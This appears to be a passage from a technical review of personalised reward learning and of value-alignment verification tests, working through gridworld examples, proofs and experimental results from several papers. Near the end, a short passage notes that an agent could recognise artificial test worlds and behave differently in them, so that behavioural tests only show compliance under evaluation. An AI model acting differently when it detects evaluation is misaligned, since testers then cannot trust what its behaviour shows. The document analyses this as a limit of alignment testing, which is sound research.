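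Barreto and colleagues simulated people so that they could control how much those people disagreed. They defined 13 features of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and each simulated person either liked or disliked each feature, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 possible people. The model didn't see these features and had to learn its own from choices on a dataset with 60,829 training examples. With 32 learned features and 10 choices from each new person, it predicted about 70% of the choices of 500 people who weren't part of training, compared with 50% for guessing. More choices from each person improved the predictions, but only slightly after the first 30.

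The features had to be learned from labelled individuals. When Barreto and colleagues took a reward model trained on everyone's choices together and refitted only its final layer to each new person, it did no better than the unadapted model. Its features apparently described average taste but not how people differ. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, performed at chance when given the 10 choices as examples in the prompt.

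The simulated people have perfectly consistent tastes, so Barreto and colleagues also used 8 or 10 existing reward models, which had learned from real human choices, as stand-ins for people. They trained on all but one of these models and fitted the remaining one with 50 choices. Personal weights matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. However, the test included only examples where at least three models disagreed with the majority, which favours a method designed for disagreement.

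Barreto and colleagues also derive a bound on how far a model's error in training can differ from its error on new people. For m raters with n choices each, the bound depends on

(variation within a rater/n + variation between raters)/m.

More choices per rater reduce only the first term, so a small group can't represent the population however many questions its members answer. If the variation is 0.1 within raters and 0.02 between them, the two terms sum to 0.0021 for 10 raters with 100 choices each and 0.00012 for 1,000 raters with one choice each. The procedure still needs several choices from each rater, though, to fit that person's weights.

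### Choosing the questions for a new person

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues independently proposed the same kind of model in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) and focused on training it with few answers. They arrange the choices in a matrix with one row per person and one column per pair of responses. A standard factorisation of this matrix gives starting values for the weights and features, which further training refines. Without these starting values, the results varied much more between training runs.

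As on the coloured board, different combinations of features and weights can give the same predictions, so an individual weight has no fixed meaning. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for interpretable directions afterwards by having GPT-4 describe the responses with the highest and lowest scores. One description, "informal vs. formal", was close to one of the contrasts used to create the data.

To question a new person, the method finds the direction in feature space about which the earlier choices give the least information, then generates two responses whose features differ in that direction. With 15 such questions, it performed as well as with more than 40 random ones. Using more than about six features brought little further improvement when there were 40 choices per person.

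One test used 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as a preference for long answers. The table compares the method with two other ways of learning personal rewards. Shenfeld and colleagues call the scores AUC in the text but win rates in the caption. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Method | 5 choices | 10 choices | 20 choices |
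|---|---|---|---|
| Linear weights on learned features | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Hidden variable inferred from the choices | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| Distance from an ideal response | 56% | 59% | 61% |

They also used a dataset of judgements from about 1,500 real people. No two of these people had judged the same prompt, so simulated judgements had to be added to learn the features. A language model judged the personalised responses better than the standard ones 76.7% of the time after 5 choices and 80.2% after 10. With instructions that the participants had written themselves, the figure was 61.9%.

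Finally, 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of responses. The first 15 choices determined the volunteer's weights, and the last 15 compared GPT-4o's normal response with a version adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This is evidence that features learned from simulated users also work for real people. But the volunteers may have preferred the adapted responses because of changes that most people would like, rather than because the responses matched their personal tastes. Adapting some responses to another volunteer's weights would have tested this.

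### Why ten choices don't contradict the rank

The exact-query count doesn't apply to pairwise choices, so using ten answers for 32 features doesn't get around the rank requirement. A reward query gives an equation for the weights, while a choice only indicates which side of a plane they are likely to lie on. Even 32 independent choices would leave a range of weights possible. Features that depend only on the prompt cancel out when both responses answer the same prompt, so no number of such choices can reveal their weights.

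In the simulation with 13 likes and dislikes, 10 choices between two options have at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes, so they can't distinguish all 8,192 possible people, even for someone who knows the true features. A single exact reward could distinguish them if the response's features gave each person a different total.

The model can still predict many choices correctly, because roughly correct weights are often enough to tell which of two responses a person will prefer. If the differences between responses were spread evenly over all directions, weights pointing 54 degrees away from the person's true weights would still predict 70% of the choices. That accuracy is useful for choosing responses, but it doesn't show that the learned weights match the person's.

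## What do the recovered weights say about alignment?

The distance between the agent's recovered weights, w, and the tester's own weights, w_H, is a poor guide to whether the agent will do what the tester wants.

On a two-by-two board, the top-left cell is green and ends the episode, the bottom-left cell is blue, and the other two are white. The tester's weights for green, white and blue are (50, −1, −50), and γ = 0.9. An agent with weights (100, −2, −100) acts as the tester wants, although its weights are 71 units from the tester's. An agent with weights (50, 6, −50) is only 7 units away but stays on white forever. Under its weights, staying is worth 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60, while walking to green from the top-right cell is worth 6 + 0.9 × 50 = 51.

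Comparing directions instead of distances doesn't help. The weights (50, 6, −50) point less than 6 degrees away from the tester's, while (50, −1, −500) point 39 degrees away yet lead to the right action in every cell of this board.

### When an agent counts as aligned

Brown and colleagues define alignment by what the agent's policy achieves under the tester's reward. Let V*_H(s) be the highest value any policy can reach from state s under that reward, and V^π_H(s) the value of the agent's policy π under the same reward. The policy is *ε-value aligned* if

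V*_H(s) − V^π_H(s) ≤ ε for every state s.

*Exact value alignment* is the case ε = 0. Under the tester's reward, the agent that stays on the white cell beside green gets −10, and the maximum possible is 44. This is 54 less than the maximum, so the agent is ε-aligned only if ε is at least 54.

The same weights can make several policies optimal. If an agent's weights are all zero, for instance, every policy is optimal, so the agent may behave well only by luck. Brown and colleagues therefore count a rational agent as exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal for its reward is also optimal for the tester's. Some policies that are optimal for the tester's reward may still be suboptimal for the agent's.

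### Building the test

The tester computes an optimal policy for w_H, then pairs every optimal action a with every suboptimal action b in each state. For each action, it computes the discounted feature totals from taking that action once and following the optimal policy afterwards. Subtracting b's totals from a's gives one row of a matrix Δ. The agent passes if every entry of Δw is positive.

On the four-cell board, the upper white cell gives the same comparison as before, between stepping onto green and bumping into the edge first. The difference in totals is (0.09, −0.9, 0). From the white corner, the route over the other white cell gives (0.81, 1.9, 0) and the route over blue gives (0.81, 1, 0.9), a difference of (0, 0.9, −0.9). The agent must therefore satisfy

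0.09 w_green − 0.9 w_white > 0

0.9 w_white − 0.9 w_blue > 0.

Green's weight must be more than ten times white's, and white's must be higher than blue's. Δ has nine rows here, but the other seven are redundant. Five are multiples of the row that compares green with white, and two require w_green > 10 w_blue, which follows from the first two conditions. On larger boards, Brown and colleagues use linear programming to find redundant rows. They leave out a row and check whether any weights that satisfy the remaining rows could violate it.

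The weights that pass form the *aligned reward polytope*, a region bounded by planes. It depends only on the environment and w_H, so the tester can compute it once and use it for every agent.

| Agent's weights | 0.09 w_green − 0.9 w_white | 0.9 w_white − 0.9 w_blue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, −1, −50) | 5.4 | 44.1 | Pass |
| (100, −2, −100) | 10.8 | 88.2 | Pass |
| (50, −1, −500) | 5.4 | 449.1 | Pass |
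| (50, 6, −50) | −0.9 | 50.4 | Fail |
| (50, 5, −50) | 0 | 49.5 | Fail |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Fail |

Each number is the value the agent would lose, by its own reward, if it took the suboptimal action once and then returned to the tester's policy. The agent with weights (50, 5, −50) loses nothing by staying on white, so it may or may not walk to green. The test excludes such agents by requiring numbers above 0. The half-spaces that describe all weights consistent with an observed policy include these agents' weights and the all-zero weights.

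### Why passing implies alignment, and how ties interfere

Suppose first that the tester has only one optimal action in each state. If Δw > 0, any single departure from the tester's policy lowers the agent's value under its own reward. The policy improvement theorem implies that a policy is optimal if no such departure improves it, so the tester's policy is also optimal for the agent. Every other action is strictly worse, so this is the agent's only optimal policy and the agent must follow it.

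The converse also holds. If the tester's policy is the agent's only optimal policy, any departure from it lowers the agent's expected return, so all entries of Δw are positive. The test is therefore exact when no policies tie for optimal.

An aligned agent can fail the test when outcomes tie for best. Suppose the tester has weights (1, 1) and the agent chooses once among outcomes with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The tester values them at 1, 1 and 0.8, so either of the first two is optimal. An agent with weights (1, 0) picks (1, 0), so it is aligned. But Δ also contains the row (0, 1) − (0.4, 0.4) = (−0.4, 0.6), whose product with the agent's weights is −0.4. The agent fails because it prefers (0.4, 0.4) to (0, 1), although it chooses neither.

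A misaligned agent can also pass, which Brown and colleagues overlook in their proof. For example, with the same two sets of weights, an agent might choose between taking (0.6, 0.6) at once and entering a second room, where it can take (1, 0) or (0, 1). These pairs are discounted totals counted from the start. The tester prefers (0.6, 0.6), worth 1.2, to the second room, worth 1. If the tester's policy happens to pick (0, 1) in that room, the only row of Δ is (0.6, 0.6) − (0, 1) = (0.6, −0.4). Multiplying this row by the agent's weights gives 0.6, so the agent passes. But it then enters the second room and takes (1, 0), which is worth 1 to it instead of 0.6. Brown and colleagues assume that the tester's policy is optimal for the agent if the agent can't do better with any action the tester considers *suboptimal*. Here the agent improves on that policy by switching between two actions that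 the tester considers equally good.

Ties between actions with identical feature totals, such as two equally long routes over white cells, are harmless because the agent is indifferent between them too. Other ties are rare if the tester's weights are arbitrary decimals, but more likely if they are round numbers, which people often choose. A tester who suspects a tie can compute all the optimal actions for the recovered weights and check whether each is optimal under w_H. This check is exact, but it requires solving the environment again for every agent, which Δ was meant to avoid.

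The result also holds only for the environment that produced Δ. An agent with weights (50, 4, −50) passes on the four-cell board because 50 is more than 10 × 4. With γ = 0.95, the weight of green would have to be more than 20 times that of white, so the same agent would stay on white. Brown and colleagues suggest combining the conditions from all the environments the agent will face, if the tester knows them in advance.

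### How accurate the weights must be

A different result links errors in the reward to losses in value. Brown and colleagues prove that a rational agent is ε-aligned if its reward R satisfies

|R(s) − R_H(s)| ≤ ε(1 − γ)/2 for every state s,

where R_H is the tester's reward. Under this condition, the value of any fixed policy changes by at most ε/2 when we replace one reward with the other, because the discounted differences add up to at most ε(1 − γ)/2 × 1/(1 − γ). So the tester's best policy is worth at most ε/2 less by the agent's reward than by the tester's. The agent's own policy is worth at least as much by the agent's reward, and going back to the tester's reward costs it at most another ε/2.

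At γ = 0.9, a difference of 0.5 in every reward guarantees only ε = 10, and at γ = 0.99 only ε = 100. The bound can't be much tighter. Suppose two cells are worth 1 and 0 to the tester but 0.5 each to the agent, which can stay in either forever. An agent that starts on the better cell may leave it for good, because both cells give it the same reward. At γ = 0.9, the tester then loses 9, close to the bound of 10.

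Recovery errors add to the possible difference between the tester's reward function and the agent's. If the recovered rewards are within 0.3 of the tester's and within 0.5 of the agent's real ones, the two may differ by up to 0.8, which guarantees only ε = 16 at γ = 0.9. In the coloured world, with a standard deviation of 2 in the answers, reducing the standard error from 0.5 to 0.05 would take 4,800 reward queries instead of 48.

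Checking Δw can take far fewer answers. With one noisy answer per colour, the estimate of 0.09 w_green − 0.9 w_white has a standard error of 1.8. If the agent shares the tester's weights, the true value is 5.4, which is three standard errors above zero, and the other condition holds by 17 standard errors. Three noisy answers would usually be enough to establish alignment on this board, even though they leave each weight uncertain by about 2. The tolerance is stricter because it covers every environment with the same states, including those where small differences in reward matter most.

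The tolerance also depends on the scale of the rewards. An agent with doubled weights differs from the tester by 50 on green, so the bound allows a loss of 1,000 even though the real loss is zero. Brown and colleagues therefore rescale both rewards to run from 0 to 1. With the tester's weights, green then earns 1, white 0.49 and blue 0, and the doubled weights give the same values.

### Verification with two test environments

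The tolerance leads to a test that doesn't recover weights or need linear rewards. The tester builds two artificial worlds with the same states as the original. In each state, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble that puts it permanently in the tester's best state with probability α and in the worst with probability 1 − α.

The tester picks α separately for each state. In the first world, α is slightly below the state's rescaled reward, so an aligned agent should stay. In the second, α is slightly above it, so an aligned agent should gamble. If the tester wants ε = 10 in the original units and γ = 0.9, rewards may differ by 0.5, or 0.005 after rescaling. The gamble from a white cell then leads to green with probability 0.485 in the first world and 0.495 in the second. An agent that stays in the first world and gambles in the second has a rescaled white reward between these two numbers.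 An agent with weights (50, 6, −50) has a rescaled white reward of 0.56, so it stays in both worlds and fails.

If the agent gives the desired answer in every state, its whole rescaled reward is within the tolerance. Brown and colleagues describe this as a test that takes two queries, regardless of the number of states. But each query returns the agent's whole policy, so on a board of 100 cells the tester must check 196 actions.

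The assumptions are strong. The tester must be able to build worlds in which any state leads by lottery to the best or worst state, and the agent must act optimally in them. Brown and colleagues allow the later environments to have different discount factors, but the tester must use the largest of these to set the tolerance, which shrinks as γ approaches 1. The result also fails for an agent with the same reward in every state. Such an agent is indifferent to every gamble, so it may give all the desired answers by chance and then do anything elsewhere. The proof does not cover this case because it divides by the difference between the agent's highest and lowest rewards, which is zero here.

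The test also fails if the agent recognises the artificial worlds and behaves differently in them. More generally, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if agents can react to signs of an evaluation, a finite set of observations shows only that an agent belongs to a class of policies that comply under evaluation.

### What the 2021 experiments tested

Brown and colleagues tested what happens after the weights are recovered, but neither their main experiments nor their appendices tested recovery from reward or value queries. When the agent could report its reward, the tester asked for the weights directly. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about how many rewards or values a tester needs in practice, or how noise affects the result.

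The gridworld experiments used 50 random boards for each combination of board size and number of features. They tested the optimal policies for 50 random sets of weights and counted how many misaligned agents each test let through. Checking Δw caught all of them with one query for the weights. A test based on preferences between trajectories also caught them all but needed more queries. These results agree with the proof, since random weights almost never produce harmful ties. But the accuracy figures cover only misaligned agents, so they don't show how often an aligned agent fails.

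Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of choosing states in which to check the agent's action. The first used states from a few especially informative trajectories and was nearly perfect, but it needed many queries. The second used only the states behind the non-redundant rows of Δ, which took fewer queries but sometimes passed misaligned agents. The third used states where the tester's best action is much better than the average action. The number of such states grew with the size of the board even when the reward stayed just as simple.

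The driving simulator has continuous states and actions, so the tester can't list every row of Δ. Instead, Brown and colleagues built tests from preferences between pairs of trajectories. A program with a hidden reward function answered 10, 25, 50 or 100 questions, and an algorithm removed redundant questions and those where the estimated difference in value was below ε. The algorithm reduced 100 questions to the perfectly accurate six-question test mentioned earlier, but using more than 50 answers brought little improvement.

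Brown and colleagues measured this accuracy using a different definition of alignment from the one above. They counted a set of weights as aligned if it agreed with the hidden reward on all the suitable questions from a pool of more than 1,000. The result therefore shows that the answers to a few questions can predict the answers to many similar ones, but not that the agents' policies were close to optimal. The best tests also came from 204 combinations of settings, each run ten times, so a typical test may do worse.

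Brown and colleagues themselves supplied the human preferences in the pilot study that reached 72%. They decided which weights were really aligned by looking at one optimal trajectory for each and judging whether it seemed reasonable. They call this "unjustified" because it ignores states that a reasonable policy rarely reaches. These labels are another possible reason accuracy fell from 100% to 72%. The 72% is also the highest accuracy over all values of ε, on a set of weights chosen so that about half were aligned, where guessing would get about 50%.

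Preference questions can also be too strict. An agent only needs to know which actions are best, but many questions compare two poor trajectories. When Brown and colleagues generated large numbers of random questions, almost no weights passed.

Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022) rebuilt the gridworld experiments from scratch in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*. They added more actions and a nonlinear relationship between features and rewards, and reported high accuracy with few false passes or failures. They consulted the original code and exchanged many emails with Brown and colleagues, so the check wasn't fully independent. It also didn't cover the driving simulator.

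### Asking the agent to explain its reward

In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) let the tester ask why a state has a certain reward. The agent reports the reward and how strongly each feature influences it. One way to measure this influence is the gradient, the change in reward per unit of each feature. For a linear reward, the gradient is w in every state, so a single gradient explanation reveals all the weights.

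An explanation can therefore distinguish weights that reward queries can't. In the world where every red tile is covered in lava, the (red, lava) weights (−10, 0) and (0, −10) give the same reward on every tile. Their gradients differ, so the tester can find out what the agent will do on a red tile without lava before the agent encounters one. This only works if the explanation matches the reward function the agent uses.

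Mahmud and colleagues say that the 2021 test can't verify behaviour in new situations. That is true when the old environment doesn't determine all the weights. But a tester who has recovered all the weights can build a new Δ for any environment whose features and transitions are known.

Mahmud and colleagues' method also corrects the agent. The agent first learns a reward from ranked trajectories. If the tester rejects an explanation, the agent offers another based on a different reward that fits the same rankings, and the tester picks the better of the two. The agent then discards rewards that conflict with this choice. Mahmud and colleagues claim that k random choices shrink the set of possible weights by a factor of 2^k on average, so seven would remove 99% of it. As with preferences between trajectories, this claim requires each choice to halve the set, which random choices generally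 don't do.

The experiments covered five tasks in which features that always occurred together in training, or were missing from it, mattered later. The table gives the average reward in the test environments, with rankings of two kinds of explanation. An absolute gradient shows how much a feature matters but not whether its weight is positive or negative, so with d features it can leave up to 2^d possible sets of weights.

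| Task | No explanations | Gradients | Absolute gradients | True reward known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stopping for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoiding lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choosing a driving route | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collecting coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

With absolute gradients, the car that had to stop for dogs did worse than with no explanations. It learned that dogs affect the reward but not whether they raise or lower it. The driving-route and coin tasks have nonlinear rewards, so one gradient doesn't reveal the whole reward function, and the agent needed 256 rankings instead of 64. More trajectories didn't make up for missing explanations. For linear rewards, accuracy stopped improving after 128 trajectories because additional ones gave no information about the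 new situations. Mahmud and colleagues don't report a study with human testers.

### Choosing questions for behaviour instead of weights

If only behaviour matters, finding every weight precisely takes more questions than necessary. On the four-cell board, a tester who knows that green is 50 and white is −1 only needs to know whether blue is below −1. Behaviour on that board is the same whether blue is −50 or −500.

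*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to questions about which of two trajectories a person prefers. The standard method picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights the most. The paper's method instead picks the question after which the remaining plausible reward functions should behave most alike, according to a measure such as whether they rank trajectories the same way. The designer can compute this measure on trajectories from the environment where the agent will work, even if all the questions come from another one.

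Ellis and colleagues tested this in three settings where the two environments differed. The first used artificial trajectories with 15 features and a linear reward. In the second, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient, and the reward had to work for a different arm. In the third, they learned a linear reward for writing quality from comments on a Reddit forum about pets and tested it on a philosophy forum. Their method beat the standard one in all three, by up to 85%. A program simulated the answers, about 95% of which agreed with the true reward.

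A tester can safely skip that question only if they know where the agent will work. If the agent moves to a board where the only short way to green crosses blue, the difference between −50 and −500 can determine its route, and the tester has to go back and ask.
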